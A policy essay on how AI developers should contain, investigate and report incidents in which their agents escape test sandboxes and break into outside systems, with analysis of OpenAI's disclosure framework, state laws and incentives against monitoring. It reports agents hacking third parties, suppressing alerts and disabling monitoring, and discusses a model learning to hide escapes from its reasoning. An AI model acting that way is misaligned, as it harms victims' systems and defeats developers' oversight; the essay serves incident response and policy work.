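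Disconnecting one machine may not stop a compromised agent. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that agents can use many tools and connected services, so a compromised one may keep acting elsewhere, according to ExecutiveGov. OpenAI's agents continued in another system after Hugging Face cut them off. The developer therefore has to cancel the passwords and keys the agent obtained, rebuild the environments it altered, and look for hidden routes back, such as code it planted to reopen access.

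On-call staff need permission to do all this. In a 30 November alert about criminals' use of AI agents, CISA urged organisations to designate people authorised to contain an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* also cites research by Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells security software and studied human attackers, but an agent under test can move at least as fast. If the reviewer had to find a vice-president before stopping a valuable training run, the agent could do more damage in the meantime.

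### Preserving the evidence

Practice 5 covers more than logs because a developer may be unable to reproduce an incident. National Law Review lists the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, network records, and the actions that software blocked. The blocked actions show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded.

Preserving evidence conflicts with containment, because wiping a machine stops the agent but also destroys the evidence. Arden can resolve this by having the shutdown software save a copy of the environment as it stops the run. If the copy would take an hour and the agent is still inside a hospital's network, Arden should cut the connection first and accept the loss of evidence.

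The agencies also advise developers to verify key facts with people and cross-check them using AI models from outside the family that caused the incident, since a closely related model might share the original's blind spots. Parnes goes further and tells organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. The receiving system's log is better evidence because the agent didn't write it. In the hospital case, that gives Arden another reason to call early, before the hospital overwrites its records.

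Investigators should then look for the same behaviour in similar agents, in case the first search was too narrow. For example, Anthropic's first scan missed a fourth break-in because the transcripts were in a separate batch.

### Telling the victim

Under Practice 8, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. If Arden's agent reached the hospital through a software supplier's server, Arden would need to notify the supplier too. National Law Review adds that developers should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders, which would let the hospital see which records the agent had changed.

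A notice can fail because of how the developer delivers it. To avoid a delay like the one that followed OpenAI's email to a public inbox in Australia, Arden can telephone, ask for the person responsible for security and get confirmation that the right team has the message.

OpenAI has a better procedure for the related task of reporting software flaws, set out in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. A second security engineer reviews each finding, and a programme manager coordinates the notices and keeps the records. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own procedure for receiving reports, such as a dedicated security address. It could easily use the same routine to notify the victims of an agent.

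Parnes objects that the federal guidance is written for the companies that run the tests, while none of the organisations their agents affected was testing an agent at the time. He is right about the intended audience, and a hospital would find little in the guidance about protecting itself. But practice 8, at least as written, does give developers a duty towards victims.

### The first report and its updates

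Under Practice 9, developers should first file whatever reports the law requires, including reports to CISA and law enforcement. They should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA's security centre. According to National Law Review, the voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. If an agent locked a hospital's database, for example, another developer would learn more from hearing that it mistook the hospital's live system for part of its test than from a report that describes only an ordinary cyberattack.

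Arden should prepare its forms in advance and complete the fields that never change. It should fill in every form from one agreed list of facts, because the hospital, DIGIT, Cal OES and the AI Office may compare their reports and mistake a contradiction for concealment.

The hospital might have its own federal duty to report by then. Healthcare is one of the 16 sectors that CIRCIA covers, and The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. The proposed version would also require companies to send supplementary reports when they learn something new.

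State law makes such updates optional for Arden. Arden should still schedule them, perhaps weekly until it understands the cause, because otherwise nobody will be responsible for correcting the guesses made on Thursday. An official who had read only Anthropic's July account of its break-ins would have concluded that a mistake in the settings was the whole problem.

The agencies regard reporting as something to do throughout an incident, even though Practice 10, on telling the public, comes last in the list. Arden could publish two sentences on Friday without revealing how the agent got in.

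### Before the agents run again

Practice 7 addresses the mistake OpenAI made in July. The company resumed its cyber evaluations two days after taking a compromised server offline, and agents were soon on the public internet again.

The agencies would have developers rebuild from versions of the model and software they have checked, repair or report every flaw the agent used, and confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown tools work. Developers should then show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions against them. A replay tests only the route the agent took last time, and a capable agent may look for another, so Arden should also have people try to break out of the repaired sandbox.

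When developers decide to restart, they need to record what risk remains and who accepted it. This helps keep them from restarting just because the repair is finished and the schedule is tight.

An incident during training poses an extra problem because the model may have learned from it. If escaping from the sandbox helped the agent complete its task, the training process may have rewarded the escape. Arden could restore a version saved before then. But if it penalised the model for writing about escapes in its reasoning, the model might learn to escape without mentioning it. The agencies call the right approach "training-safe recovery", meaning the repair must neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

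### Which steps the law requires

Only a few of these steps are legal duties, and some of those apply only if the company signed the Code or published a promise.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Severity levels and a rule for calling lawyers | Voluntary in detail, but large frontier developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and then follow their plan |
| Assigned responsibility | Expected of companies that signed the EU Code |
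| Incident records | At least five years under the Code; voluntary under federal practice 5 |
| Containment and checks before restarting | Voluntary under federal practices 6 and 7 |
| Notice to the victim | Voluntary under federal practice 8, though contracts or privacy law may require it |
| First report to an authority | Compulsory if the event meets a legal definition |
| Updates | Expected under the Code; optional in California and New York |

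The voluntary steps may acquire some legal weight. According to National Law Review, the federal practices will probably become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and the new definitions will probably appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If the hospital sued Arden, its lawyers could ask why Arden had no one reading severe alerts overnight when federal agencies had advised it to prepare. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response guide to cover AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction.

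### OpenAI's targets of six and 12 business days

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan; cybersecurity incidents have a separate plan. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. As part of the response, OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report.

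That covers most of the steps Arden needs, but the published version doesn't define the severity levels or set a time for the legal check, and those details determine how quickly a report can be made. OpenAI writes that once it has determined that an incident is reportable, it will gather information for the report from "the investigation and remediation phase". In New York, the 72-hour period could begin well before that determination.

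The second procedure covers public disclosure. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. In a statement quoted in EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases.

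Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that reviewers assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to make it public. They then assign the case to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports targets of six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable.

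Neither account specifies when the six or 12 days begin. Suppose an OpenAI researcher notices a possible incident on Monday 1 March 2027 and flags it on 8 March, and reviewers assign it to the fastest track on 15 March. Six business days would end on 9 March if counted from the first observation, 16 March if counted from the flag, and 23 March if counted from the assignment. If the count starts at assignment, OpenAI could meet its target 22 days after the researcher first noticed the possible incident.

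The first six reports show how much a reporting target's starting point can matter. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI published 114, 69 and 38 days after discovering those cases. It had no targets to meet then. Some of the events were much older. In one case discovered on 25 May, a model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. Fried and Sabin date two uploads of that kind to October and January. If this was the October upload, it went undetected for nearly seven months, and a target that ran from discovery would not have shortened that delay.

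Even the fastest track is slower than some legal deadlines. Six business days always include a weekend, so they last at least eight calendar days, longer than New York's 72 hours or the Code's five days for a cybersecurity breach. Twelve business days last at least 16 calendar days, just over California's limit. These delays are not a problem as long as OpenAI treats publication and legal reporting as separate tasks.

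A bigger gap is that the slowest track, meant for complex cases and particularly those that involve outsiders, has no time limit for disclosure. These are also the cases most likely to have a victim. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't promise to. A fixed deadline for telephoning the victim, separate from the public account, would remove most of the danger of having no deadline for public disclosure.

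The procedure improves on the law in other respects. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that a case can qualify even if it caused no harm. The procedure could therefore cover near misses that the state laws ignore. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report explains how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, which is useful for judging its monitoring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is also working on ways to report such cases to the US government. All of this is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it.

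### Anthropic, Google and Meta

California requires every large frontier developer to publish a response procedure, so Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI must all explain theirs. The law doesn't require them to promise to tell the public or a victim within a set number of days. The useful points to compare are whether each plan specifies when its time limits start, gives someone authority to notify, and covers events that fall short of the legal definitions.

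Their conduct in 2026 allows a rougher comparison. Google took about four months to publicly confirm its model's May break-ins, and The Indian Express counts Meta and Anthropic among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened. Anthropic was much faster after discovering the false tip, telling the police nine days later. Under OpenAI's target of six business days from discovery, the public account would have been due a day before the police were told. But the tip involved an outside party, so OpenAI's reviewers might have put it on the track with no deadline.

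## Whether reporting duties discourage monitoring and candour

A developer that has to report only what it knows may decide that it would rather know less. This objection applies to every law whose deadline starts with the developer's knowledge. It has four steps:

1. The deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident.
2. The developer learns of incidents through its own monitoring.
3. A report costs money and exposes the developer to penalties and lawsuits.
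4. The developer therefore gains by monitoring less, or by writing down less of what it finds.

Whether Arden gains by not monitoring depends on how likely an outsider is to expose the incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that Arden expects one reportable incident a year in its tests. Monitoring the tests costs $1 million, and reporting the incident costs $4 million in staff time, lawyers' fees and legal consequences. If Arden doesn't monitor and an outsider exposes the incident, it loses $20 million. Monitoring and reporting cost $5 million in total, so not monitoring has a lower expected cost if the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent.

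The calculation leaves out the main reason to monitor, which is to stop an agent before it does expensive damage, sometimes to the developer's own systems. But it helps show what lawmakers can change. They can reduce what developers lose by reporting honestly, make exposure more damaging or more likely, or require monitoring.

### How well each step holds

The first step holds because no AI law yet treats a developer as knowing what it ought to have known. Under the reasonable-belief trigger in New York and Illinois, a developer gains little by refusing to draw the conclusion from facts it has collected, but it can still gain by not collecting them.

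Developers can learn of incidents from people's reports as well as from monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But tests, unlike cloud services, have no customers to complain when something breaks. When Anthropic found that its models had entered other organisations' systems, the first three it identified had noticed nothing. A developer can therefore most easily stay unaware of incidents in testing, where many of the 2026 incidents happened.

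There is good evidence that people fear the legal consequences of reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, and found that individuals and companies commonly cite fear of liability and uncertainty about the law as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the other side in a lawsuit couldn't obtain the reports. Physicians may behave differently after a real mistake, though.

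Developers can also face legal action for not reporting. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) notes that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, after the company allegedly failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A developer therefore has to weigh the legal risk of reporting an incident against the risk of being found to have withheld it.

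The conclusion that developers will monitor less is the weakest step in the argument. None of the studies that Wei and Heim cite on these points measured how much companies monitored before and after a reporting duty took effect. The closest evidence concerns data breaches. Kesari (2023), as summarised by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred unsafe practices. If companies had mainly responded by monitoring less, there would be little reason to expect identity theft to fall.

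The same research also found that companies used gaps in the law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Carmakers similarly denied defects and gave confusing answers when US regulators were unclear about which safety documents the companies had to hand over. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same faults it had said were not safety problems.

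Developers are more likely to record less than to switch monitors off, because recording less takes little effort, is hard to detect and still lets them watch their agents. Wei and Heim cite research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer documents when they expect those documents to appear in a lawsuit.

After July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched millions of old records and published embarrassing results, although no AI law clearly required the searches. The objection that reporting duties discourage monitoring and candour predicts the opposite. But the companies were under intense public attention, and California had not yet sued anyone over the findings.

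Searching old logs is also the kind of monitoring that developers have the least incentive to do. A live monitor protects the developer because it can stop an agent, but a search of last year's transcripts can't undo a break-in, and its most immediate results are apologies and evidence for a lawsuit. A developer that followed its incentives closely would keep its live monitors and skip the search. That would be a serious loss, because developers found most of the 2026 incidents by searching old logs.

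### What California did with OpenAI's disclosures

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents, under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that predate SB 53. State officials had said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. OpenAI had therefore published its account though SB 53 did not require it to.

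KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October, OpenAI announced that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers need to hear about findings like this. Bonta cites it against OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

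He also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators of more than 80, so about two thirds were not public, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. But if Parnes and OpenAI were counting similar events, his guess of more than 80 incidents across four companies was probably too low.

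The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state's other requests could cost much more. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, they include orders to change how OpenAI operates and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

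OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and cited its published reports as evidence of transparency. The objection has merit, because a state can most easily build a case against the company that has published the most. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, stonewalling investigators and discouraging employees from speaking up, and publishing less would have made those accusations harder to answer.

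Lawyers at other companies could draw either lesson from the case. The evidence is too thin to support even a guess, but a cautious lawyer might well recommend both promising less about safety and explaining less about failures.

### Why a useful report helps a plaintiff

Suppose Arden's download server had been open to the internet since March, and that in April an engineer asked to close the connection but her manager postponed the work to avoid delaying a test. A regulator would want to know all of this, because the delay explains the break-in better than the open connection does. The freight company's lawyers would want to know it even more, because it is evidence that Arden knew of the danger and accepted it.

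The conflict is mild for a first notice, which can describe the open connection and the working password without discussing who knew about them. It becomes severe when the developer has to explain the root cause, which the EU Code of Practice calls for in later reports. California largely avoids the problem by requiring only a short description, but officials there may never learn about the engineer's request.

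#### Legal privilege

*Legal privilege* lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and US law also protects many documents it prepares for litigation it expects. Arden could have its lawyers direct the investigation and keep their analysis from the freight company. But the underlying facts are not privileged, so Arden couldn't refuse to disclose the time the agent logged in just because an engineer had told it to a lawyer.

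Privilege may not cover the investigators' report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer whose published plan promises an investigation after every incident could have to hand over its reports for the same reason.

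Most US courts also hold that a company gives up privilege in a document by showing it to a regulator. Arden's lawyers might therefore send the regulator a thin report and keep the full analysis to themselves, or ask the investigators not to write a full analysis. Either choice makes it harder for Arden's engineers to learn what went wrong.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by limiting how reports can be used in court. Under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, a company doesn't waive privilege by submitting a report, and the report can't be used as evidence, though plaintiffs can still seek the original logs. SB 53 has no comparable rule.

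#### Admissions and public records

The European Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this gives companies only limited protection. A regulator or court could still use the facts in Arden's report, such as when staff first read the alert, to decide that Arden was to blame.

Exemptions from public-records laws have a similar limit. California's SB 53, as published on CounselStack, exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and protected employees' reports. New York also exempts incident reports. Journalists and competitors can't obtain these exempt records through public-records requests. However, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so a report could reach the office that brings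 the lawsuit.

### Compulsory monitoring

If developers are sometimes better off not knowing about incidents, the most direct remedy is to require them to monitor for them. OpenAI proposed a version of this on 21 August 2026. In *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Constantin (2026) describes the company as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

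The proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI's definition, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, is conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is valuable because it covers near misses. The definition would include the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare breach.

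The duty would not cover the false police tip or the visa forms, which involved no confidential information. It would also not cover an agent that took over only the developer's own servers, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal security controls. The quoted wording does not specify how good the monitoring must be. OpenAI was already extending its monitors to training and evaluation, so the duty would probably be less of a burden for it than for a competitor that had not started.

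A monitoring duty without minimum standards can make monitoring worse. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company has to report only what a risk assessment reveals, and nobody sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it badly. The same incentive applies to monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap.

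A regulator could set a standard for monitoring by having an evaluator plant 20 false incidents in a developer's test runs and count how many the developer's staff recognise within a day. If they caught 14, the regulator would have a detection rate of 70% without waiting for a real break-in. Developers might tune their monitors to the planted cases, so the evaluator would have to keep changing the cases.

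The duty also has to cover what happens after detection. The complaint against OpenAI describes an agent that escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

California's suit could also lead to court-ordered monitoring. It would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Legislation would be fairer, because a court order would bind only OpenAI and a competitor that had disclosed less could carry on as before.

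### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators weaken a developer's incentive to avoid monitoring because they make incidents more likely to be discovered. In Arden's calculation, if evaluators raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 30 per cent, the expected cost of not monitoring would rise from $2 million to $6 million, and monitoring would become cheaper.

California's November recommendations rely heavily on this approach. Newsom ordered them in September, asking agencies for proposals on external evaluators and on reporting "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed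 evaluators would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them.

Evaluators need access and independence, and companies control much of both. Jackson (2025) notes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that METR reported only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' November story on the recommendations. An evaluator might feel more of that pressure if its findings go straight to the state, because each finding could start an investigation of its client.

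The recommendations address this by letting the state revoke the licences of evaluators who aren't independent enough. They also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which would remove most of the commercial pressure. But the state would then need staff who could tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

Another recommendation works against the rest. It would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing programme. The surcharge would not stop any compulsory auditing, but it would make extra auditing more expensive.

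### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what their company has left out, and SB 53 protects those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no comparable protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Act instead has a registration programme for developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). An engineer in New York who believed her employer was hiding an incident would have to look to other laws for protection.

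California's panel would extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Contractors matter because outside firms help run tests, and an evaluation partner was involved in the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's break-ins. Former employees often speak more freely once they have left.

This remedy works much better when a manager has suppressed a report, which an employee can disclose, than when nobody has noticed the break-in. She could still report that monitoring was missing, and lawmakers should protect her if she does. Legal protection also doesn't remove the fear of retaliation. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people worry about retaliation even when a reporting system is anonymous, and in a small monitoring team a colleague may easily guess who made the report.

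### Penalties for late reports, and protection for prompt ones

A penalty for late reporting punishes developers that knew about an incident and delayed, but not those that never looked, so by itself it makes monitoring slightly riskier. In Arden's calculation, it raises the $5 million cost of monitoring and reporting but not the cost of not monitoring.

California's panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, a day less than New York allows. If the deadline still ran from discovery, developers would have to report known incidents sooner, but discovering an incident would also become riskier for them. The shorter deadline therefore makes sense only alongside the panel's proposals on independent testing.

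The penalty for a late report should also grow with the delay. A developer that would pay the same on day four as on day 90 has little reason to hurry once it has missed a 72-hour deadline. A separate penalty for inadequate monitoring would correct the imbalance that favours ignorance. If it added $20 million to Arden's loss when an outsider exposed an incident, ignorance would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure was below 12.5 per cent.

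Lawmakers can also reduce the cost of honest reports with a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions. If that cut the cost of Arden's report from $4 million to $1 million, Arden would expect to save money by staying ignorant only if the chance of exposure was below 10 per cent.

The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown.

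The railways copied the system with much less success, even though NASA runs their version too. Only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Legal protection and a trusted recipient were evidently not enough to make the rail version succeed.

The aviation scheme would be harder to apply to AI developers. A pilot who reports her own mistake is one of many thousands, so NASA can hide who she is. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a report that an agent broke into Hugging Face would identify the agent's developer even if it didn't name the company. The aviation scheme also doesn't protect reports of accidents or crimes. A safe harbour on the same terms might therefore protect reports of near misses but not of a break-in.

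The biggest danger is that a safe harbour would protect careless developers, who could run unsafe tests, report each escape promptly and avoid any penalty. Lawmakers could limit this by protecting only developers that met the monitoring standard, told the victim, preserved the evidence and repaired the fault. They should also keep the victim's right to compensation, so that the freight company doesn't lose its claim because Arden reported the incident. Developers would still have some fear of liability, but it would be for real damage.

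### Separate systems for learning and punishment

Wei and Heim explain that a single reporting system seldom serves both learning and accountability well, because learning depends on people volunteering their mistakes and accountability requires the power to punish them. The table applies their main design choices to SB 53.

| Design choice | Suits learning | Suits accountability | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
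| Recipient | An agency that can't punish | A regulator | Cal OES receives; the Attorney General can sue |
| Who reports | Companies, staff, users and other outsiders | Companies and the public | Developers must; the public may |
| Severity | Near misses as well as harm | Serious harm | Mostly death or injury |
| Legal force | Usually voluntary | Usually compulsory | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Anonymous or confidential | Known to the regulator | Known to officials, hidden from the public |
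| Use afterwards | Shared lessons | Audits and penalties | Annual summary; penalties for failing to report |

SB 53 requires reports only for narrow categories of incident, as an accountability system would, but it sends them to Cal OES, which is better suited to learning from them because it can't punish developers. Developers still can't count on their reports staying with Cal OES. California could therefore receive too few reports to learn much from, and developers could write them too guardedly for it to understand what happened.

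Wei and Heim also distinguish safety, security and rights incidents. Details of a security flaw can help attackers, but lessons about a model's behaviour are useful only if other developers hear them. A break-in by an AI agent involves both a security flaw and the model's behaviour, so the report may need a restricted part and a part that can be shared more widely.

They suggest separate systems, and near misses are the obvious place to start. In one hospital study they cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A system that collected only cases of major harm would have missed almost all the incidents the hospital could learn from. They report broad agreement that a voluntarily reported near miss should not lead to punishment.

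Whether developers should have to report near misses is more controversial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that voluntary information sharing generally suits near misses better. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. The railway scheme shows that voluntary systems can fail for lack of members. A duty to report near misses, with a guarantee that officials won't use the reports to impose penalties, would avoid that problem.

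GovAI's policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, combines compulsory reporting with protection. It recommends that policymakers:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer
- specify which data developers must preserve
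- try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

Making agents traceable to their developers would improve the developers' incentives. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but didn't know whose agents were responsible. If victims could identify the developer themselves, not knowing about an incident would protect the developer much less. Requiring developers to preserve data would make it harder for them to hide what happened, but they could comply by creating fewer records, so the rule must also specify what to record.

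It makes sense to try out safe harbours before making them permanent, because the evidence from other industries is mixed. A trial could compare how quickly developers report incidents and how much they disclose about the causes, with and without protection. Few serious incidents may occur during a trial, which is another reason to include near misses.

### Who should see the reports

The case for confidentiality is strongest while a flaw is unfixed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that incident reports can leak data, and that attackers could exploit reporting systems to design attacks that evade them. It recommends protecting reports from disclosure and making any tampering detectable. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and they will write more frankly if they don't expect their reports to be made public.

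But outsiders can contribute a lot. Arnold and Llerena point out that experts outside government were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face break-in, and that some of the best questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that discussion. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

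The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) explains that California informs the public about incidents mainly through an annual report that combines and anonymises them. Because there are so few developers, readers may be able to guess who was involved in a well-known case. But they won't be able to tell whether one company accounts for most of the other incidents, which a customer choosing between developers would want to know.

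Victims have a stronger claim to prompt notice than the public does, so Arden should have to tell the freight company immediately, whatever happens to the official report. The public account could be delayed for up to 90 days, and officials could extend that limit if the flaw was still open. This would allow time for the repair without letting Arden choose the publication date.

Governments may also keep too much from one another. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing information from assessments of models' internal use. They argue that most of the work of reporting is done once the information exists, and that the information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". National security is mainly a federal responsibility, and a state office may not have the expertise to recognise a warning.

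Companies may reasonably worry that each new recipient of a report could leak it or use it to prosecute them. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this concern by allowing information sharing with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. US states could make similar agreements with federal agencies, including limits on using the information for enforcement.

Better sharing could also reduce the work of reporting. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies, and some are duplicates. By contrast, a company can report an oil spill or a railway accident once to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which forwards the report to the agencies that need it. A similar centre for AI incidents would spare Arden from writing several accounts of the same incident.
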